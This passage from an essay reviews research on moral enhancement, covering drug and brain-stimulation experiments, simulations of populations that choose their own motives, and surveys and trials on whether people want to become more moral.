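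*What Moral Virtues Should We Enhance?*, a report of a lecture that Crockett gave in Oxford, points out that the change in the first row looks like an enhancement to a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, and an impairment to a consequentialist. A utilitarian who opposes that change might welcome the one in the second row, and would have to add up the effects of both to decide about the drug. The ultimatum game might matter more, because most people never face a runaway trolley but face unfair offers fairly often. However, people who accept every unfair offer will probably get more of them.

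The trolley result is also weaker evidence about utilitarianism than it looks, because citalopram might have made people less willing to hurt others without changing their concern for strangers. If so, the drug's effect would be only a small setback for a utilitarian who wants moral enhancement to aim at impartial concern.

The result is most accurately described in terms of traits, as a gain in gentleness and a loss in readiness to punish, but that description doesn't settle whether the change is a moral improvement. At the lecture, Crockett asked whether people could agree on a list of virtues to enhance, so that scientists would know what to look for. The philosopher Regina Rini replied that philosophers have been debating a very similar question for nearly 3,000 years. A list would help with some drugs, but not much with citalopram, which seems to strengthen one virtue while weakening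 another.

*What Moral Virtues Should We Enhance?* suggests agreeing on virtues for particular roles instead. A parole judge and a fighter pilot need different virtues, and a short-acting drug might let a psychiatrist have one set at work and another at home with the children. A reader pointed out in the comments that people disagree about roles too, since it is unclear whether judges should think more about consequences or about rules. The reader gave racial bias as an example of something nobody wants in a judge, and Douglas had also started with racial bias in 2008.

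In 2015 Crockett and colleagues tested how citalopram affects decisions with more at stake. Volunteers chose how much money they would give up to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. On placebo, people gave up about 35 pence to avoid a shock to themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger one. On citalopram, they gave up about 60 pence and 73 pence. The amount they gave up for the stranger rose by about two thirds, but the proportional increase for themselves was slightly larger. The drug seems to have made harm in general more unpleasant to them, which is good for strangers but isn't quite the same as caring more about them.

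The citalopram experiments are small compared with the later oxytocin research. In the 2010 study, the drug had larger effects on people who were already more empathic, whereas oxytocin, if Vogt and colleagues are right, works on people who lack trust. A drug that makes gentle people gentler but barely changes callous people could widen the gap between them, and callous people would find more people who accept unfair offers.

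Brain stimulation produces similar trade-offs. In 2013 Christian Ruff and colleagues passed a weak current through the right side of women's foreheads while they decided how much money to share with another player. One direction of current made them share more when the other player could punish them, and less when nobody could. Reversing the current had the opposite effects. Someone who tested only the first situation could conclude that the stimulation makes people fairer. In 2017 a related team found that stimulation reduced cheating among 145 people who could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. In a follow-up with 156 people, it did so only when the participants themselves stood to gain, not when they were lying for somebody else. Honesty may therefore be too broad a target for these methods, and a designer would have to specify which kinds of lies to reduce.

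Fewer experiments of this kind have tested psychedelics and similar drugs. A 2014 trial of MDMA with 32 people used social value orientation, Fabiano's favourite measure. A dose of 125 mg made the men's choices more prosocial, but not the women's, and it made people worse at recognising negative emotions in faces. In a 2017 trial with 32 people, psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, increased emotional empathy but did not change judgements of moral dilemmas. Someone who wanted to make people kinder might find both drugs promising, though trouble noticing that others are angry or afraid would make it harder to act kindly.

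In all these experiments, the researchers chose the dose, the drug wore off, and participants never got to decide, while still under its influence, whether to take more. So the results are almost no evidence about whether moral enhancement reinforces itself, and there seems to be no trial of repeated, voluntary moral enhancement. A simple first test would be to offer half the participants a second dose while the first was still working, and the other half a second dose a month later. If the first half accepted much more often, that would be some evidence for Fabiano's worry.

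### A population that chooses its own motives

Nobody can test a drug on a whole country, so Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) simulated a population in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*. Each of the 100 agents has its own weights for how much its own gains and other agents' gains matter to it. In each of 5,000 rounds, every agent plays ten games with randomly chosen partners. Each agent has two scores. Vitality measures what the agent has gained, and satisfaction measures how good the outcomes were by the agent's own weights.

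Suppose a game gives an agent 6 units and its partner 2. The agent's vitality rises by 6 whatever it cares about, but its satisfaction depends on how it weights the two gains. A pure altruist, which counts only its partner's gain, gets a satisfaction of 2. A prosocial agent, which weights each gain at 0.5, gets 4. An agent that wants both players to lose, which Sandberg and Fabiano call sadomasochist, weights each gain at −0.5 and gets −4.

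After each round, agents compare themselves with others and move their weights partway towards those of more successful agents. This represents people taking a drug because it seems to have worked for their neighbours. There is also a 1% chance that a weight changes at random. The simulation can also replace the agents with the lowest vitality, because people need more than satisfaction to survive.

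That last rule turned out to matter most:

| Agents removed for low vitality | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|
| None | Either prosocial or sadomasochist |
| About 1% | A shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents |
| 5% | Almost always prosocial |
| More than 5% | Prosocial, and increasingly stable |

In both outcomes in the first row, everybody can be satisfied at once. In one, everybody wants the largest joint gain. In the other, everybody is a sadomasochist and wants the largest joint loss, so they are all satisfied even though they are ruined. Competitive agents can't all be satisfied, because each wants to come out ahead. Neither can martyrs, because each wants to lose so that the other gains. Agents that copy satisfied neighbours therefore drift towards one of the two orientations that can satisfy everybody.

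Sandberg and Fabiano got much the same results when they changed the games, the starting population, and whether agents judged success by their own values or by those of the agent they were copying. They conclude that a broadly prosocial population is fairly stable even when people can choose their motives freely.

However, Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic removal rate is below 5%, and quite possibly below 1%, because few people in rich countries die of poverty. At that rate, the population in their simulation does not stabilize. With little or no removal, it stays prosocial only if agents can change only their prosocial and individualistic tendencies. The practical lesson may therefore be about which enhancement products to allow, and someone would have to keep the others off the market.

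The population seems to end up near the human average mainly because the simulation removes the losers, not because it replaces them with typical humans. When Sandberg and Fabiano replaced the losers with copies of randomly chosen agents instead, the results were very similar, only more varied. This check matters because the original rule replaces five agents out of 100 with typical humans in every round. Over 5,000 rounds, that adds 25,000 typical humans, which would almost certainly bring the population close to the human average.

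A deeper problem is that the agents care about nothing except satisfaction. Real people might refuse to become sadists however satisfied sadists appeared to be. They might also follow a religion, a law or their parents. Simulations like this one can show what would happen if people copied whoever seemed happiest, but not whether people would do that.

Satisfaction is a poor guide for another reason. When the agents played only the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, the population switched between long periods of cooperation and long periods of cheating. Agents that were used to cheating sometimes became less satisfied as cooperation spread, even though they were gaining more. When each agent tried to increase its own satisfaction, everyone could also end up less satisfied. A government that judged a moral enhancement by asking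 people how satisfied they were afterwards could be badly misled.

### Agents that look before they change

Sandberg and Fabiano also considered a single agent that reasons about its motives instead of copying a neighbour. It predicts how it would act with different weights and judges the results by its current weights. Selfish agents surrounded by typical humans conclude that they should become more prosocial because they would gain more.

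An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Clara and Tom each get 30 points if both cooperate and 15 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 40 and the other gets nothing. Clara cares only about her own points, so she always cheats. Tom gives a weight of 0.7 to his own points and 0.3 to hers. If his partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 30 to him and cheating is worth 28, so he cooperates. If his partner cheats, cooperating is worth 12 and cheating is worth 15, so he cheats. Because Clara always cheats, Tom cheats too, and both get 15.

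If Clara took a pill that made her value Tom's points as much as her own, she would always cooperate, and Tom would cooperate with her. She would get 30 points instead of 15, which is better even by her old, selfish standard. But the change benefits her only because agents in the simulation know each other's motives exactly, so Tom can see that she has changed. If Tom wrongly believed that Clara had taken the pill, she could cheat and get 40 points, so a selfish person may do best by only pretending to take it.

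The simulated altruists conclude the opposite, that they should give some weight to their own gains. Prosocial agents have no reason to change. The altruists' result is mildly surprising in a paper that Fabiano helped to write, because it is the reverse of the runaway change in Steve's first story. An altruist here wants to be less extreme than it is, so its *b* in the earlier model would be below 1. A selfish agent that looked further ahead would become an altruist and then find a reason to become selfish again, so it would be unstable but hardly trapped.

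These agents keep a motive only if it brings about the results they want, whereas Steve came to value non-violence for itself. Nobody has measured which way of thinking is more common among people who have changed their own motives. The reasoning also assumes that everyone else stays the same, which is plausible for the first person to buy a drug but not once many people have bought it.

The first people to buy moral enhancement would be dealing with people who hadn't bought it. Shook and Giordano (2017), in *Moral Bioenhancement for Social Welfare*, expect that most encounters would involve at most one enhanced person, and that the results would vary with the setting. They ask how much smaller a pay rise a woman should accept from her manager once she is less selfish, and how much more of the housework she should do. They observe that everybody would like others to become less selfish while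 staying as selfish as they are themselves. They use this to argue that moral enhancement cannot be separated from changes to institutions. A company with fixed pay scales would protect the woman better than making her more self-interested would.

### Outsiders and cheats

Sandberg and Fabiano left out conflict between groups, which they accept could reverse their results. In the best-known model of such conflict, published in 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated small groups living in conditions like those of early humans. Each agent inherits two traits. It is either altruistic towards its own group or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Tolerant agents gain from dealing with other groups. Altruists who are also hostile fight for their group, and the group with more fighters tends to win and to replace the losers with its own descendants.

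The simulated populations spent most of their time near one of two states: mostly tolerant, selfish agents with little war, or mostly hostile, altruistic agents with frequent war. Neither altruism nor hostility could easily have spread alone, because altruists made themselves worse off by helping others and hostile agents gave up the gains from trade. But agents with both traits won wars. Tolerant altruists, presumably the kind of people Persson and Savulescu would like more of, also lost out by helping others, and they did not fight.

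Fabiano relies on this kind of model when he warns that more cooperation could bring more parochialism. The model supports his warning less than it seems to, because two traits can spread together when people with both win wars, even if entirely different brain processes produce them. In that case, a drug could increase one without the other. The experiments of Israel and Marsh suggest that this is possible, at least in the short term. The evolutionary model is more relevant to a genetic programme that selected for altruism by choosing people from highly altruistic families.

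It also raises a worry about tolerant altruists with hostile neighbours. Sandberg and Fabiano write that on such models the tolerant altruists would lose every time. This follows if the side with more willing fighters wins, as in Choi and Bowles's simulation. Modern countries also win wars through wealth, alliances and technology, and a population that cooperates well with foreigners may have more of all three. But a country thinking of becoming kinder without its neighbours doing the same would have reason to keep some people prepared to defend it.

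The other omission is cheats inside the group. In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Bowles and Peter Richerson asked how people could have evolved to punish cheats even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. They noticed that someone who always contributes to a common task gives up the same amount however many others cheat, while someone who punishes cheats loses a lot when there are many of them and almost nothing when there are few. Once punishment has made cheating rare, punishers therefore do hardly any worse than contributors who never punish anyone, and a little competition between groups is enough for punishers to persist. In their simulations, cooperation lasted in much larger groups with punishment than without it.

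The second half of the citalopram result therefore matters more than a few rejected offers would suggest. An example with invented numbers shows why. In a town of 100 people, anyone who cheats on a shared task saves 2 units. Fifty people are willing to punish cheats, and each takes 0.05 units from every cheat they catch. A cheat caught by all fifty loses 2.5 units and ends up 0.5 units worse off. If a drug made everybody gentler and the number of punishers fell to 35, a cheat would lose only 1.75 units and end up 0.25 units better off. Each cheat would then encourage another, even though most of the townspeople were kinder than before.

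A trial with a few volunteers would not show this, because the number of punishers in their town would barely fall.

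## What surveys and long-term studies show about people who want to change

The agents in Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation copied whoever seemed most satisfied. Real people have opinions about which traits are good and which parts of themselves they would change. Fabiano relies on those opinions both in proposing to begin with traits that nearly everyone finds desirable and in expecting people who have changed a moral trait to want more of the same change.

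### How far people agree about virtues

In 2005 Katherine Dahlsgaard, Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman compared texts from eight traditions: Confucianism, Taoism, Buddhism, Hinduism, Athenian philosophy, Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Six broad virtues recurred and became the headings of the character strengths model. Justice and humanity appeared in all eight traditions, but the researchers did not find courage on the Confucian, Taoist or Buddhist lists.

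Religious and philosophical texts show what sages recommended, which may not be what ordinary people admired. Robert Biswas-Diener asked 123 Maasai in Kenya, 71 Inughuit in northern Greenland and 519 students in Illinois about the model's 24 strengths. In all three groups, most people said the strengths existed and were worth having. They disagreed about how important some were, such as modesty.

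The most impressive evidence of agreement comes from anthropologists' field reports. In 2019 Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched reports on 60 societies for moral opinions about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 opinions they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone bold enough to steal openly. A computer analysis of texts about 256 societies later found the same themes in most of those societies.

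This is good evidence for Fabiano's starting point, but helping one's group and deferring to superiors are among the seven. Strengthening everything that people everywhere approve of would therefore strengthen the group loyalty that Persson and Savulescu blame for our failure to cooperate across borders.

Fabiano himself doubts that there is a simple universal morality. He notes that cross-cultural studies have reached different conclusions, and contrasts the work of Dahlsgaard's team with that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In 1992 Schwartz described ten types of value that conflict with one another, so that people who care a lot about power tend to care less about everyone's welfare. He was asking what mattered to people in life, including pleasure and success, so his list was bound to differ from a list of virtues.

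People also rank Schwartz's values more similarly than Fabiano's comparison suggests. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that teachers in 56 countries and students in 54 tended to rank benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top and power near the bottom, with benevolence usually first. Benevolence here means caring for the people one is close to, and universalism means caring for everyone. A designer who followed this ranking would therefore put family and friends ahead of strangers, the preference a utilitarian would most like to weaken.

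Justice is on nearly every list, but people mean different things by it. When Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised a widely used questionnaire about moral values in 2023, using data from 19 countries, they had to split fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). Jim's three farmers would all have agreed that he should be fair, but they could still have argued about the water.

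### Which parts of themselves people would change

People may admire a trait without wanting more of it, or want more of it without being willing to take a drug to get it. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people which abilities they would improve with a pill. Participants were much less willing to alter traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Memory and alertness were fairly popular choices, but only about one in ten would have taken a pill to become kinder.

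That reluctance may not be very firm. When Riis and his colleagues tested advertising slogans, one that promised to enable people to be who they really were made participants as willing to alter a fundamental trait as a less fundamental one. Companies selling moral enhancement would presumably soon learn to advertise it this way.

People aren't especially keen to become more moral, even when drugs aren't involved. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change on various traits, and 958 people who knew them well what changes they would like to see in them. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productivity. In one of the two samples, becoming less anxious was a top-three goal for 48% of people, becoming more compassionate for 9%, and becoming more moral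 in general for 3% (Reynolds, *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, 2020).

Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, found much the same with the 24 character strengths. They surveyed 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for a course to increase their well-being, and 6,787 English-speaking visitors to a website about character. On average, people wanted more of every strength, including fairness and kindness. But when some participants in the German-speaking study had to pick strengths to train, self-control came first with 16%. Kindness got 1%, and fairness and teamwork got less than 1% each.

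*What's in It for Me?* (2025), which reports four studies in Britain, supports two explanations for why people are less interested in improving their moral traits than other traits: they think they are already good enough, and they expect other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. They did not think that moral traits were harder to change. Gander and Wagner's data suggest something similar. The more closely a strength was associated with morality, the less people wanted to change it, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other features of the strengths, including how closely each was associated with well-being.

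People may be more willing to improve someone else than themselves. In 2017 Jona Specker, Maartje Schermer and Peter Reiner asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old bully whose school offers a four-week programme to increase empathy. Respondents were told that the programme was either a daily pill or a daily video game, and that their own child was either the bully or the victim. They were open to the game but mostly opposed the pill, although both were described as having the same result.

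If these answers predict what people would do, few would buy a drug sold only to make them more moral. They might buy one for anxiety or self-control that also affected their morals, but then they would not have chosen the moral change. Persson and Savulescu's proposal depends on large numbers of people taking part, so it would probably require pressure from governments or employers, or the kind of advertising that Riis tested.

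### Whether an improved person seems the same

Riis's result suggests that people refuse some enhancements because they want to remain themselves. In 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols explored this idea with imaginary cases, such as a man who has had part of his brain replaced and an old friend not seen for decades. Participants thought that a change in moral traits did more to make somebody a different person than the loss of memories, and far more than a change in eyesight. A year later, Strohminger and Nichols asked 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases whether the patient still seemed like the same person, and found that moral change again mattered most.

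These cases mostly involve loss or unspecified change. In 2017, Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels asked people to imagine changes in themselves, and improvements seemed to disturb their sense of being the same person less than deterioration did. Getting worse felt more disruptive to people who had expected to get better.

These studies measure how people judge identity, not whether it persists, but such judgements could affect what people do after an enhancement. Suppose Steve believes that a pill has made him a better man. Based on Molouki and Bartels's results, he would probably feel that he is still himself and that going back would threaten who he is. That would give him a further reason to refuse a reversal, even if the pill had been a mistake.

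### Whether people with more of a trait want more still

The earlier model of Steve's pills had a number, *b*, for how far a person's ideal moves when the person moves. In that model, the change that somebody still wants is the ideal weight minus the present one, which comes to

(*b* − 1)(*w* − 0.5).

If *b* is below 1, people with a lot of a trait should want a smaller increase in it than people with little of it, and if *b* is above 1, they should want a larger one. So a survey that asks people how much of a trait they have and how much more they would like gives a rough hint about *b*.

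Gander and Wagner asked both questions. For most of the 24 strengths, people who had less of a strength wanted more of it, as we'd expect with *b* below 1. The average correlation was −0.26 among the German speakers and −0.14 among the English speakers. It was −0.15 when friends and relatives rated the German speakers' strengths, so the pattern doesn't come only from gloomy people rating themselves low and also wanting to improve. These correlations are weak. The largest accounts for about 7% of the differences in how much change people wanted.

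Spirituality was the exception in both samples. The more spiritual people were, the more spiritual they wanted to become. This is the pattern Fabiano fears, perhaps because people with little spirituality may not feel they lack anything, while believers may think nobody can have too much of it. Gander and Wagner also mention earlier research in which the most manipulative people, if anything, wanted to become more manipulative.

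The link between having little of a trait and wanting more of it seems to be weaker for moral traits. Sun and Goodwin found that people's goals were less closely related to their current levels for moral traits than for other traits, and earlier work on honesty and humility found no relationship. If there really is none, *b* is about 1, and people would stay wherever a pill had put them. But careless answers also push a correlation towards zero, and people may have given little thought to how honest they would like to be.

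Comparing different people is a poor way to learn what would happen if one person changed. Very spiritual people may have become so because they always wanted to be, whereas a drug might make someone more spiritual without making them want to be.

Gander and Wagner's average participant wanted a bit more of everything, whereas the model assumed that a person of ordinary weight was content. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that someone at 0.5 has an ideal of 0.55, and that the ideal still rises by *b* for each unit the person moves. If *b* is 0.5, they will settle at 0.60, and if it is 0.8, at 0.75. If *b* is 0.9, they will slowly approach the maximum, even though *b* never exceeds 1. In that last case, someone who ignores gaps of 0.03 or less would stop after five pills, at about 0.70. Even so, a mild and universal wish to be better could take people a long way without the runaway effect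 that Fabiano describes.

### What happened to people who changed themselves

Studies that follow people over time are a better test, and one suggests that wanting to change achieves very little. University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?* describes a study that asked students and members of the public how they would like to change, then surveyed the students again after six months and the public after a year. People's wishes did not predict the changes they wanted, and some people changed in the opposite direction. Gander and Wagner cite other research in which such goals did predict change, so the question is not settled.

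People who want to change their personality traits change more when they have help. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a smartphone app on about 1,500 adults. Each person chose one of the Big Five traits to raise or lower, and for three months a chatbot gave them small tasks, feedback and encouragement. Those who wanted to raise a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher at the end, and those who wanted to lower one rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends and relatives noticed the increases (0.35 standard deviations) but did not clearly notice the decreases. The changes were still there three months later.

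Those figures probably overstate the app's effect. The control group waited only a month before getting the app, so nobody knows how untreated people would have changed over the full three months. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, reanalysed the data from the 552 people who completed the final questionnaire, out of 1,523 who completed the first. People who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable, but had not changed on the other parts of extraversion. In this analysis, the changes observers reported were too small to distinguish from chance.

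Hardly anyone used the app for moral improvement. The closest goal it offered was to become more agreeable, which at most 44 of the 552 can have chosen, judging by the group sizes Olaru and colleagues list. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports a very large gain in conscientiousness (0.93) among those treated in a trial of another app, but only 44 people were left at the end of the trial. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions* describes the effects in this field as generally small and variable.

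Psychotherapy provides much more data. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, most of them of clinical treatments, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks, which lasted after treatment ended. According to Olaru and colleagues, most of the change came early and levelled off after eight to ten weeks. This is mildly reassuring, because it means that patients did not keep becoming calmer indefinitely. But neuroticism changed most, and few people value calmness the way Steve came to value peace.

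Some researchers have tried to change moral motives directly. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv had students do exercises that emphasised helping others, while a control group did similar exercises about recycling. The first group came to value benevolence more, and the effect lasted at least four weeks. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments of this kind. In 2018, Anne Böckler and colleagues reported on a nine-month programme of mental training. Three months of practising compassion and gratitude made people behave more altruistically in tests such as economic games, but training in taking other people's perspective did not. Perspective-taking, the capacity Paulo would target, may still have improved their moral judgement, which the games did not test.

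So moral motives can shift and stay shifted for a while. None of these trials seems to have reported whether people who had become kinder wanted to be kinder still. Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) come closest in *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, which examines the gap between the personality people have and the one they would like. They point out that this gap may close because people improve or because they accept themselves as they are. In the model's terms, self-acceptance moves the ideal towards the person, even if the person doesn't change. If a trial recorded only whether people wanted further change, its results could not show whether a pill had improved them or they had become more accepting of themselves.

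### Whether one good act leads to another

Psychologists have spent much longer studying the related question of what people do after behaving well. Some expect moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to relax their standards. Others expect moral consistency, in which a good deed makes people see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

In a 2009 licensing experiment, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin had 46 students write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then asked them to donate to charity. Students who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, those who used neutral words $2.71, and those who used unflattering words $5.30. Irene Blanken and colleagues later repeated the procedure with larger samples and found no such effect.

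Blanken's team nevertheless found an average licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations when they combined 91 studies in 2015. But studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method gave an estimate of 0.18 and another gave about zero. In a more recent meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, the effect was large when somebody was watching (0.65) and small when nobody was (0.13), which may explain some of the confusion. Perhaps people relax mainly because their reputation is safe, without changing their idea of how good they ought to be.

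The classic evidence for consistency is a 1966 study in which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later studies have usually found much smaller effects. Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues found in 2012 that a good deed was more likely to lead to another if it had required some sacrifice, so taking a pill would be a poor way to start because it requires so little.

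If moral enhancement led to licensing, Steve would think after his first pill that he had done his share. He would want less further change, or even let the effect lapse, and *b* would be well below 1. If it led to consistency, he would think of himself as a peaceful man and want to stay one, so *b* would be near 1. Neither effect alone would raise *b* above 1, because wanting to live up to what one has become doesn't mean wanting to go beyond it. The householders went further only because a stranger asked them to, much as Gandhi was repeatedly offered money.

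Both literatures are also about acts. A student who gives less after writing a flattering story has the same character as before, and the experiment usually ends within the hour. To measure *b*, researchers would have to change a moral trait in people chosen at random, and ask them before and afterwards how much of the trait they had and how much they thought ideal. If Steve went from 3.0 to 3.4 on some scale and his ideal went from 4.0 to 4.1, his *b* would be 0.25. He could easily rate himself wrongly, since a man who has become more honest may notice more of his own lies and think he is less honest. The researchers would therefore also need reports from people who know him, or records of what he did. They would also have to offer him a real second dose, because people often say they want to change and then don't try.

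Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues set out a research agenda for such trials in *Volitional Personality Development* (2026), and ask for longer follow-up, better control groups and several kinds of measurement. Sample size may be the hardest problem. Suppose a drug raised a trait by 0.3 standard deviations. If *b* were 0.9, people's ideals would rise by 0.27, and if it were 1.1, by 0.33. A simple trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to tell these apart reliably, or perhaps half that if it also measured everyone's ideals at the start. It would also have to keep most of them to the end, but Stieger's app had lost nearly two thirds of its users after three months.
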